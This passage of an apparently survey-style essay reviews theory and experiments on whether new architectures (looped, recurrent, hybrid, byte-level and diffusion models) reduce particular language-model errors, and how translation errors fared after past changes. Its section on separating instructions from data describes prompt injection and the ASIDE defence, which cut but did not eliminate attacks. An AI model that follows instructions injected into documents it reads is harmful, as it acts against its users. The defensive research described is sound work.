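Writing out the working also takes time, and some tasks need a long chain of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how long the chain has to be. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for multiplying numbers, finding a median, and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. These bounds apply to a simplified transformer in which attention selects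 a single token instead of averaging over many, so they may not carry over exactly to real models.

Erasing the chain also lowers scores on less artificial problems. Without it, the open reasoning models that He and colleagues tested scored 52 to 60 percentage points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence for a limit of the architecture, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on MATH-500, and a model trained to work in writing may do badly without writing for reasons other than its architecture.

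### Running the layers again

A looped model can take extra steps without putting them into words. It can follow 1,000 swaps by combining them in pairs. In the first round it merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, leaving 500 rearrangements. The next round leaves 250, and after ten rounds only one remains. The model does all the merging within a round in parallel, so doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, whereas a chain of thought would need twice as many notes.

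*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) gives a looped transformer that solves a general form of this problem with close to the minimum depth and far fewer parameters than an unlooped network. Loops can also do more than chains of thought of the same length. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that loops can do whatever a chain can in the same number of steps. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) attributes a stronger result to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). A transformer can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of links if its number of loops grows as log n, but a chain of log n tokens leaves it within TC⁰. Each loop updates the vectors of all the tokens, while each step of a chain adds a single token.

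Looping removes the fixed-depth limit only if the number of loops grows with the input. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) observes that a looped network is a deep network whose layers share parameters, so an ordinary network of the same depth can represent anything it can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the depth of the matching circuit increases with the number of loops. A diffusion language model that always refines its answer in, say, 20 passes also has a fixed depth.

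The practical advantage of looping is that the user can choose the depth after training. But the proofs don't show that a network trained with 8 loops will still work with 16. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier research in which running a recurrent model for too long made its answers worse.

### What a fixed-size state forgets

Recurrent models have the opposite weakness. Suppose the state of such a model has b bits. It can take at most 2ᵇ values, so if there are more than 2ᵇ possible texts, at least two of them must leave the model in the same state. The model treats those two texts identically afterwards, so it can't repeat both correctly. For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 values, too few for the 2,048 strings of 11 bits. This argument doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, and it holds however the model updates its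 state and however well developers train it.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings that are exponentially long relative to its size, while a model with a fixed-size state can't. It also found that trained transformers were far better than state-space models at copying from a text and retrieving information from it. Transformers have this advantage because they store a key and a value for every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes for a 7-billion-parameter model. For a text of 32,000 tokens, an attention layer of a common memory-saving type stores 128 MiB, while one of the paper's recurrent layers stores about 1 MiB whatever the text's length.

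The counting argument is a poor guide to when a real model will start to forget. A state of 1 MiB has more than 8 million bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so one layer could in principle store about half a million arbitrary tokens. Yet in tests by Merrill, Li and colleagues, a small recurrent model that had to report one entry from a list of 128 zeros and ones was right only 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Eight 16-bit numbers could store the whole list, so the state was almost certainly large enough. The model more likely failed because it hadn't learned to store the entries in a form it could look up.

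### Swapping numbers inside a state

A recurrent model ought at least to be good at the cups, since it can update its state after every swap. Older recurrent networks can indeed play the game with a single layer. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba and S4, a related state-space model, are also confined to TC⁰. Both update their state h with a rule of the form

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the new token's vector and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. In Mamba, the token influences Aᵢ, but Aᵢ is diagonal: it rescales each number in the state separately and never moves a number to another place. Several rescalings also have the same combined effect in any order, whereas the result of several swaps depends on the order. S4 uses the same matrix A for every token.

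The remedy is to use a full matrix that depends on the token. Swapping cups 1 and 3 then means multiplying the state by a matrix that exchanges its first and third numbers. When Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tried this, a single layer learned to track rearrangements at every length they tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

Updating the state with full matrices takes a lot of computation, but an update that takes less can also perform a swap. DeltaNet and its relatives build the matrix from a single vector k of length one. Suppose a ball is under the first of two cups, so the state is (1, 0), and k = (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying the state by I − kkᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, gives (½, ½), which loses the ball's position. Multiplying by I − 2kkᵀ instead gives (0, 1), which swaps the cups. Merrill, Li and colleagues include this factor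 of 2 in their model and note that Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear do not. In their tests with five variables and 128 updates, a recurrent model with the factor was almost always right, while one without it was right 22% of the time, barely better than guessing.

These richer updates can do more than follow cups. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that four layers of DeltaNet or of RWKV-7, another recurrent design, can multiply long sequences of 3 × 3 matrices, which is at least as hard as following cups. But tracking takes much more memory when the swaps are uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers swaps that happen only with some probability. A model that keeps a probability for every possible arrangement needs 120 numbers for five objects and about 3.6 million for ten.

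### Putting the two kinds of layer together

Hybrids can combine the strengths of transformers and recurrent models. Merrill, Li and colleagues study a task in which a program stores a long list of zeros and ones, along with five variables that each hold a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, then looks up the entry at the position that one of them now holds. If the usual conjecture is true, a transformer can't follow enough swaps, and a purely recurrent model can't hold a long enough list. A hybrid can do both, using recurrent layers to follow the swaps and attention to look up the entry. In tests with 128 swaps and a list of 128 entries, a small hybrid was almost perfect, but its accuracy fell to 57% without the factor of 2.

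They also proved, more generally, that a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹ if it may add blank tokens to its input. These problems include evaluating any formula built from "and" and "or". Transformers with the same blank tokens can solve only the problems in TC⁰. Hybrids can therefore solve problems that neither of the architectures they combine can. Merrill, Li and colleagues argue that developers can train hybrids in parallel about as well as transformers.

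Hybrids still depend on attention for recall. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) had hybrids read a text and then kept only one of their two memories, either attention's stored keys and values or the recurrent state. The models could not retrieve particular items from the recurrent state alone. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) analyses a design that tries to make better use of attention's memory by letting recurrent layers fetch a few of the best-matching entries. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a three-layer hybrid can usually solve one recall task even if its attention covers only a limited window of recent tokens.

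Some tasks, however, require about as much computation as full attention. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) considers a model that must find the two most similar documents in a large set. A set of 1,000 documents has about 500,000 pairs. The paper proves that a transformer can do this task and that, if an unproved conjecture about the speed of such searches is true, no algorithm can do it in "truly subquadratic" time, such as n^1.9. The result covers Mamba, faster approximations of attention, and any future design that runs in truly subquadratic time. It doesn't rule out hybrids that keep some full attention layers, because their running time is still quadratic.

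### Able to compute, but not to learn

Proofs about what an architecture can represent show only whether suitable parameters exist, not whether training will find them. Multiplication lies within TC⁰, so the fixed-depth limit doesn't prevent a transformer from multiplying long numbers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. A model with 12 layers did no better. Both models learned the digits at the ends of the product but not most of those in the middle. The last digit of a product depends on one pair of digits, while the fourth from the right depends on ten, some of them through carries.

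Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, the training examples began with full written working, and the researchers removed a little more of it at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The same small network then multiplied with 100% accuracy without writing any working. In the second, the network never saw written working, but training also required it to predict the running sum behind each digit of the answer. It reached 99% accuracy. In the network trained by the first method, Bai and colleagues found that the first layer stored products of pairs of digits and the second layer collected the ones it needed. The only architectural change was a small extra output that the running-sum method added to provide the training signal.

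*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation and attributes the failure to writing the digits in a line. If a network receives the products of the digits in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. A change of architecture can therefore also fix multiplication. But the success of a network built for one task doesn't show that the transformer's architecture caused the failure, since the same transformer succeeded with better training.

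In a similar case from the cup experiments, he and colleagues also tested a game with 60 possible results that a fixed-depth circuit can solve exactly. At 128 moves, their transformers without a chain were right only a quarter of the time, because they had not learned the solution in training.

### From proofs to ordinary use

The TC⁰ theorem implies that a fixed-depth transformer must fail at the cups once there are enough swaps, but that number may be very large. If each round of merging takes two layers, 40 layers are enough for about a million swaps, far more than any novel or email thread contains. The theorem therefore can't explain why a large model loses track of the ball after a few swaps. Without its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right at most 3% of the time after four rotations, while a four-layer transformer trained for the game could follow about 30 moves. The version in words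 is harder because the model has to look up the effect of each rotation, but depth is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The proofs also concern exact answers in the worst case, and most requests don't resemble the worst case. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) suggests a more modest use for the proofs: predicting which tokens should be easier for each design to predict. Attention should help where the next word repeats something earlier in the text, and recurrence should help where the next word depends on a series of changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

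Some new designs only exchange one limit for another. A purely recurrent model with richer updates can track the cups as they are swapped, but it cannot copy a long enough text. Looping and chain of thought remove the limit on sequential work, but they take more time. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and parallel training is what makes very large models affordable. Hybrids come closest to a real gain, because they can track swaps without giving up recall or much parallelism. They must still store keys and values for the whole text, though in fewer layers.

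Based on this theory, a new architecture has a good chance of reducing one kind of error, losing track of changes when the model must answer immediately. Today's models can already get around that limit by writing out the steps or running a short program, so a forecast about this error has to specify whether the model may do either.

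## Experiments that change the architecture and measure the errors

Even when a theorem shows what an architecture makes possible, we need experiments to find out what trained networks do. The ideal experiment would train two networks that differ only in architecture and count their errors. Researchers would train both on the same text with the same amount of computation, and would take equal care in tuning settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters.

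These conditions can conflict. A byte-level model divides a text into about four times as many pieces as a model with a tokenizer, so it normally does more computation to read the same text. If both models are limited to the same amount of computation, the byte-level model reads less text. Tuning is hard to match too. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) trains every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. That removes many differences, but a design that needs other settings would look worse than it is.

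The software that runs a finished model can also distort a comparison, because a tester could blame the architecture for a problem the software caused. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid as a counterpart to Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters. After post-training, the hybrid scored much lower with two speed optimisations on than with both off. They suspect that small rounding errors built up as the recurrent layers updated their state, because storing the state more precisely raised the scores about as much as turning the optimisations off.

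Most published comparisons fall short of the ideal. A study has good control if it changes one part of the network and keeps the data and training the same, fair control if a few known differences remain, and poor control if its models were trained on different data.

### Invented facts

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) ran 20 hallucination tests on transformers, recurrent models and hybrids with up to 70 billion parameters. Some tests measured factuality (whether an answer is true), and others measured faithfulness (whether an answer follows the text or instructions in the prompt). No family of models did better overall, but the families differed greatly on particular tests.

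On PopQA, a test of little-known facts, the transformer Falcon scored 17.5 out of 100, and FalconMamba, a recurrent model from the same developer, scored 0.7. The hybrid Jamba scored 0.4, against 31.9 for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. The recurrent models did better on MemoTrap, where the task is to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than early". FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models store fewer rare facts but follow the prompt more closely.

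The comparison was poorly controlled because the models were trained on different data. The PopQA result is also odd. FalconMamba averaged 39.9 to Falcon's 33.0 on the four question-answering tests that include PopQA, so it must have done much better on the other three. PopQA gave credit only for an exact match, so a model that gives the right name in a longer sentence can score nothing. A score close to zero may therefore reflect how a model phrases its answers more than what it knows.

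Huang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test. They replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with Mamba layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers and retrained them on the same text. With a quarter of the layers changed, the Mamba version scored 35.7 for faithfulness and the reset version 31.4. After both had the same instruction training, the scores were 35.9 and 35.7, so the Mamba version's advantage had almost disappeared. With half of the layers changed, it disappeared completely. For factuality, the two versions were within half a point of each other before instruction training, and the Mamba version was about a point lower afterwards.

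A larger and newer comparison gives no sign that hybrids are worse at recalling rare facts. Olmo Hybrid replaces three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with recurrent layers, and it was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. After the last stage of post-training that Merrill and colleagues tested, it scored 21.0 on PopQA and Olmo 3 scored 20.7. Its lead was larger after an earlier stage, 25.1 to 20.8, but the two models had used somewhat different data at that point. The comparison is only moderately controlled, because the batch sizes and some other training details also differed.

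Both Olmo models answered just over a fifth of the PopQA questions correctly. PopQA scores a false answer and "I don't know" the same way, so these results don't show how often the models gave false answers. They do suggest that changing how tokens exchange information has little effect on how many rare facts a model can recall, which is what we would expect from the theorems about facts without a pattern.

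### Facts asked in reverse

The original reversal experiment by Berglund and colleagues tested the same facts in two directions but didn't compare architectures. Diffusion models later looked like a natural remedy, because they learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The developers of LLaDA, one such model, asked it to complete pairs of lines from Chinese poems. It did better than GPT-4o at supplying the earlier line but much worse at supplying the later one. The two models differ in almost everything, including size and training data, so the test can't show what caused the difference in results.

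Coda-Forno and colleagues separated the possible causes more carefully by training small transformers from scratch on an invented world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The networks saw most facts in both directions but 200 test facts in only one. A left-to-right network with ordinary next-word training recalled almost none of the test facts in reverse. A network that read in both directions and learned to fill in blanks recalled all of them.

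The left-to-right network reached 99.5% with the masked copies described earlier, so a new architecture that reads in both directions wasn't necessary. It wasn't sufficient either, because both kinds of network fell to zero without practice at predicting the item that the test would ask for.

Architecture can still affect how well that practice carries over to the reverse question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that filling the blank in "___ is B" is a different task from filling the blank in "B is ___". To study this, it trained one-layer diffusion models on pairs of letters such as d and D, always with the lower-case letter first. Each model then had to fill in the lower-case letter after the upper-case one.

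The experiment changed only the signal that encodes each token's position, keeping the objective and the data the same. With sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when the signal was added to the token's own vector. Accuracy rose to 43.1% with RoPE, the method in most current language models, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. It reached 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance. All three models scored at least 98% in the direction they were trained on, and a comparable left-to-right model scored zero in reverse.

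The explanation is that RoPE and ALiBi don't alter the value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on, so the network can store the link from D to d once and use it wherever D appears. If the position signal is mixed into the token's vector instead, what D contributes depends on its place in the sequence. The experiment is well controlled, but the task is tiny. LLaDA showed a weaker version of the same pattern when researchers trained it on sentences such as "Alice's child is Bob". The probability of the correct reverse answer rose during training but stayed below that of the forward answer.

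Large diffusion models have only partly solved the problem. *DiffER* (2026) found that a diffusion model with 92% accuracy on a reversal test did worse when the question was reworded or when the data covered one direction much better than the other. About 27% of the model's errors came from names it produced only in fragments. *DiffER* concludes that a remedy requires changes to training and data as well as architecture.

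### Spelling

The best experimental evidence for a new architecture comes from spelling. Researchers usually measure spelling ability with CUTE, a benchmark of questions about the characters in a word and the words in a sentence. One example in *StochasTok* (2025) is to add a "b" after every "e" in "there", which gives "thebreb".

Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that an 8-billion-parameter version of their Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes into chunks of varying length, scored 54.1% on CUTE. A version of Llama 3 they trained on the same data scored 27.5%.

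Newer byte-level models have done much better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and ordinary models from scratch on roughly equal amounts of text. The byte-level design has no built-in chunks, and every layer processes every byte. With 3 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 80.83%, getting about one question in five wrong, while the byte-level model scored 99.93%, getting about one in 1,400 wrong.

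The comparison is only moderately well controlled, because the byte-level models processed more tokens and had two extra training aids, one of which gave them information about short strings of neighbouring bytes. But extra computation is unlikely to explain the result, because the smallest byte-level model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.19% and easily beat the ordinary model with 3 billion. The models were tested after fine-tuning, a further round of training, so the scores don't measure how well a byte-level model learns to spell from ordinary text alone.

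*Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model with a fairly short period of extra training. The model learned about characters from this training only when it included spelling exercises, which made up about 0.04% of the data. The researchers also trained the original Olmo 3 on the same extra data without changing its tokenizer. CUTE scores were 56.9% for the original, 72.9% for the original with the extra data, and 78.6% for the byte-level version. Of the 21.7 points gained, 16 therefore came from the data and the other 5.7 came from the switch to bytes.

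Access to letters also doesn't guarantee that a model can manipulate them. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte-level model called AU-Net with an ordinary model of 7.5 billion parameters. AU-Net was better at spelling words out (97.3% against 91.5%) and at putting spelled-out words back together (91.7% against 80.6%). But it was worse at saying whether a word contained a given letter, and neither model swapped two letters correctly more than 2% of the time. The ordinary model scored 91.5% on spelling even though most words in its input aren't split into letters.

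Fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference between AU-Net's results and those of Wang and colleagues, but the arrangement of layers may also matter. Designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net save computation by running most layers on chunks instead of single bytes. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that a plain byte-level model beat such designs on CUTE by about five points. Keeping attention at the level of characters helped most. There was no clear winner on general benchmarks, so a developer who cares more about speed than spelling has a reason to choose a design that uses chunks.

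The evidence at larger scale comes from converting a finished model. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with 27 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and trained it further, leaving the design of its layers unchanged. When the model answered without writing out its working, its score rose from 75.2% to 84.0% on CUTE and from 81.6% to 93.9% on a similar Chinese test. They didn't report results for a version of Qwen that kept its original vocabulary and received the same extra training, which included a large dictionary of Chinese characters. *Bolmo* shows that such a comparison can change how much of the gain one attributes to the switch to bytes.

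The conversion also made some things worse. On the same hardware, the new model produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed. It was worse at giving the pronunciation and stroke count of Chinese characters. It also tended to repeat itself, and in one check after deployment, 46% of its answers contained repeated phrases, compared with 6% for an unrelated commercial model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a later version to avoid repetition, the first attempt reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 97.7% to 80.7%, and another round of training recovered most of the loss. A forecast of how a new architecture will affect errors therefore needs to include the errors it introduces.

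### Puzzles that take many steps

In 2025, the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model as a new way to solve problems that defeat language models. It has only 27 million parameters, split between a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They attributed the result to the two modules, which they compared to how the brain works at different speeds.

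ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested this explanation later that year in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on private puzzles. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and left the rest of the system unchanged. On the public puzzles, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original model without being tuned for the task.

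Most of the benefit came from repeated refinement, in which the system feeds its answer back into the network and tries again. A single round of refinement added about 13 points. Refinement mattered most during training, when the network learned from it how to improve a flawed attempt. ARC Prize also found that the model learned mainly from the example grids of the puzzles on which it would later be tested. It couldn't attempt a new puzzle without more training, unlike a language model, which has to answer whatever a user types.

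The Tiny Recursive Model supports this reading. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, removed the hierarchy, kept the refinement and used about a quarter as many parameters. Her model reached about 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When she replaced attention with a simpler layer that mixes the cells of a grid in a fixed pattern, accuracy rose from about 75% to 87% on hard Sudoku puzzles but fell from 85% to zero on large mazes. This well-controlled comparison shows that a component can be much better for one kind of puzzle and useless for another.

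The newest claim of this kind concerns BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway that reasons with vectors instead of words. In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that Pathway had tested the model on ARC-AGI puzzles and said it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Pathway made this comparison itself, between two unrelated systems, and it's mainly about cost. It doesn't show which part of BDH-CQ is responsible for the savings, or whether the design would reduce errors in a general language model. The best general language models already score far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than these small networks.

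There is better evidence that recurrent layers help with tracking changes. In the tests with variables and updates described earlier, small hybrids stayed almost perfect while transformers quickly failed. But the advantage hasn't clearly carried over to ordinary reasoning. Olmo Hybrid was slightly ahead of Olmo 3 on mathematics before post-training, but afterwards it scored 10.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while Olmo 3 scored 20.4%. Merrill and colleagues reused a post-training recipe designed for Olmo 3, and they think that data adapted to the hybrid could improve its results. That is plausible, and if so, a better architecture may make more mistakes until developers learn how to train it.

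Recurrent models can also fail where transformers succeed. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained a transformer and a Mamba model with the same number of parameters on an artificial comparison task. The transformer learned to answer questions unlike those in its training, especially when the training included written reasoning steps. The Mamba model failed entirely on those questions.

Merrill and colleagues also compared how well closely matched models with up to a billion parameters predict text. Hybrids did better, and the researchers project that they would need between 1.3 and 1.9 times less data than transformers to predict equally well. However, hybrids without the factor of 2 that lets a recurrent layer swap items in its state did about as well as those with it. It is therefore unclear whether this swapping ability, which matters in the proofs, is what makes hybrids better at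 predicting text. Better prediction also doesn't show which errors, if any, become rarer.

### Finding information in long texts

Olmo Hybrid scored higher than the transformer Olmo 3 on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding particular items in a long text, even though a hybrid has less room to store the text word for word. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9% when the researchers extended both models to long texts in the same way. The hybrid reached 85.0% with another method, which removes the position signal from the attention layers. The researchers didn't report Olmo 3's score with that method, so only the six-point difference is a fair comparison of the two designs.

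The hybrid scored slightly lower at 4,000 tokens, 92.8% against 95.8%. Olmo 3 also isn't the strongest possible transformer for long texts, because three-quarters of its layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. In the same researchers' tests at 32,000 tokens, Qwen 3, a transformer with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.1% and the hybrid scored 86.4%, though Qwen 3 had trained on six times as much data. Falcon Mamba, which has no attention at all, scored 68.2% at 4,000 tokens and 4.7% at 32,000. Its training data were different too, but one would expect such a drop from a model with a state of fixed size.

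### Learning that lasts

Some architectures are designed to let a model learn while it is in use. Titans, which Google researchers described at the end of 2024, adds a small network that serves as a memory. As the model processes text, it adjusts the memory's parameters to reduce the memory's error in predicting the incoming information. Passages that the memory predicts poorly cause larger adjustments, and old contents gradually fade to make room. *Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper from some of the same researchers, develops the idea into a model whose parts change at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current text, and the slow parts are meant to retain information for longer after the fast parts have lost it.

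The developers report better recall of information in very long texts, using models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters. This is closer to a larger working memory than to lasting learning. Lasting learning would also require the operator to save each user's changed memory and load it again in the next session, which is a decision about how to run the model.

The larger obstacle is that new training can damage what a model has already learned. In pilot experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to write shorter working. Its accuracy stayed at 49% when it trained on its own recent correct answers, but fell by 5 to 14 points when it trained on text that others had written, however good that text was. In another pilot, they trained a model on narrow material and then tried to repair the damage with ordinary data. The model's general behaviour recovered, but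 its lost abilities did not.

These experiments changed the data and kept the architecture, so they can't show that a new architecture would fail. But they suggest a model that learns from its users would face a hard version of the problem, because users' messages are text the model didn't write. A convincing test of a new design would teach the model something in one session, ask about it in a later one, and check its older abilities in both sessions.

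### Separating instructions from data

A standard transformer uses the same vector for a word whether it appears in the user's request or in a document that the user wants summarised. *ASIDE* (2025) changes this by rotating the vector of every token in the document by 90 degrees. If a vector had only two numbers, (3, 1) would become (−1, 3). The rotation adds no parameters and loses no information, and the network can distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens from the first layer onwards.

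In tests on several versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, the modified models separated instructions from data much better than the ordinary versions and were about as useful on normal tasks. Prompt injection also succeeded less often, even without special warnings in the prompt or extra safety training. The control appears good because the comparison used the same model families with and without the change.

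The result supports the idea that a missing channel for instructions contributes to the problem, but the method only made attacks succeed less often and did not eliminate them. The tests covered only single exchanges, in which it is clear what counts as an instruction. An assistant that reads its own notes, calls tools and talks to several people has to decide which of these sources to take instructions from, and a rotation can only mark the text after that decision is made. *ASIDE* suggests combining the method with protections outside the model.

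### The results by kind of error

Spelling errors are the only kind these experiments came close to removing, and the largest effects mostly come from small networks or narrow tests. The scores are accuracies unless the table gives an error rate.

| Error class | Change tried | Effect | Control | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Mamba layers replace some attention layers (Huang and colleagues) | Factuality about the same, or a point lower after tuning | Good | 8 billion parameters |
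| Hallucination (rare facts) | Recurrent layers replace three-quarters of attention layers (Merrill and colleagues) | 20.7% to 21.0% on PopQA | Fair | 7 billion |
| Reverse recall | Practice at filling in blanks, with no new architecture (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Near 0% to 99.5% | Good | Small networks; a less controlled test at 4 billion |
| Reverse recall | A different position signal (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*) | 11.5% to 99.8% | Good | One layer |
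| Spelling | Bytes instead of tokens, trained from scratch (Wang and colleagues) | Error rate from 19% to 0.07% on CUTE | Fair | 3 billion |
| Spelling | Conversion of a finished model to bytes (Zhang and colleagues) | Error rate from 25% to 16% on CUTE | Fair | 27 billion |
| Losing track (swaps) | Recurrent layers with richer updates (Merrill and colleagues) | Almost perfect on a task where transformers fail | Good | Small networks |
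| Losing track (puzzles) | Two modules instead of a plain transformer (Hierarchical Reasoning Model) | About 5 points on ARC-AGI-1; refinement helped more | Good | 27 million |
| Missed information | Recurrent layers replace three-quarters of attention layers (Merrill and colleagues) | 70.9% to 76.9% at 64,000 tokens | Fair | 7 billion |
| No lasting learning | Memory that changes during reading (Titans, *Nested Learning*) | Better recall within long texts; little evidence across sessions | Fair | About 1.3 billion |
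| Instructions and data | Rotated vectors for data (*ASIDE*) | Fewer successful attacks in single exchanges | Good | Open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models |

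## Which errors survived earlier changes of architecture

Past changes of architecture provide evidence that small experiments can't, because they affected systems that people used. But developers usually changed the training data, network size and training method at about the same time, so if an error disappeared after a change of architecture, the architecture may not be the reason.

The choice of errors to follow also matters, because anyone looking back can find some that a new architecture fixed and others that survived. A fairer method is to start with a list written before the change, and machine translation has one. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) described six weaknesses of the leading translation systems in June 2017, the month Google's researchers published the transformer.

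### The list from 2017

Koehn and Knowles studied translation systems built from recurrent networks with attention. One network processed the source sentence, a second produced the translation piece by piece, and attention let the second draw on any part of the source. They compared these systems with phrase-based ones, which use an older statistical method to assemble a translation from short phrases found in existing translations.

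The neural systems did worse on text unlike their training text and needed more data. They had trouble with some rare words and with very long sentences. Their attention did not always fall on the word they were translating. A more thorough search for the most probable translation often produced a worse one.

Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks in translation, which was a change of architecture. Many people now translate with large language models, which differ from the earlier transformer translators mainly in data and scale. *Salute the Classic* (2024) re-examined the six weaknesses with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, and compared it with a smaller dedicated translator. Both are transformers, with different arrangements of layers. Llama 2 is also far larger, and it was trained on a vast amount of ordinary text before the researchers trained it to translate.

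Most of these studies measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one by a human. BLEU is only a rough guide to quality. When *Salute the Classic* compared three systems on Chinese literature, Google Translate had the highest BLEU score but the lowest marks from human judges.

### Unfamiliar text

Koehn and Knowles trained translation systems on one kind of text and tested them on others. After training on medical documents, a recurrent system averaged 2.0 BLEU on legal, technical and religious texts and on film subtitles, while a phrase-based system averaged 6.6.

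The neural errors were also harder to notice. Given the German sentence "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), a recurrent system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", while a phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around". A reader who knows no German can tell that the phrase-based system has failed, but not that the recurrent one has.

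In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) repeated the medical test with a transformer. It scored 61.5 on medical text but averaged only 11.7 on the four unfamiliar kinds of text, where a phrase-based system averaged 11.8. The test sentences were new, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2017. Still, the transformer nearly matched the phrase-based system, whereas the recurrent system had scored far below it.

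Müller and colleagues then trained the same transformer architecture on all five kinds of text, and its average score on the four tests rose from 11.7 to 35.4. But a lack of data can't explain everything, because a phrase-based system trained on the same medical documents as the transformer scored 21.4 on technical text, compared with the transformer's 17.1. Müller and colleagues think the design of neural translators also contributes, because it doesn't force the network to account for every part of the source sentence, as a phrase-based system must.

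The weakness on unfamiliar text survived both changes. A transformer in *Progressive Translation* (2023) scored 30.0 on familiar text and 8.3 on unfamiliar text. Llama 2 did better than the dedicated translation model on both, but it lost as much as 40 points when trained on the Koran and tested on law. After training on medical text, it mistranslated a reference to a crime scene as the scene of an accident. A larger version of Llama 2 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

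### Invented translations

Translation researchers call "Take heed of your own souls" a hallucination, meaning fluent text that has nothing to do with the source. The term is narrower here than a false statement about the world, but this kind of error is just as hard to spot without checking.

A member of Müller's team judged 100 translations of each kind of text without knowing which system had produced them. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the transformer's translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the phrase-based system's. On medical text, the figures were 2% and 1%. Hallucination therefore became much more common when neural networks replaced the older method.

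Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, studied hallucination in recurrent systems and found that many common variants of the architecture were susceptible. They looked for sentences whose translation turned into nonsense after a small change to the input. *Hallucination*, a blog post detailing their results, reports that they found such a change for 73% of sentences when the system always took the most probable next word, and for 48% when it searched more widely. A very small transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. This figure may be an average over many changes to the input rather than a share of sentences, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

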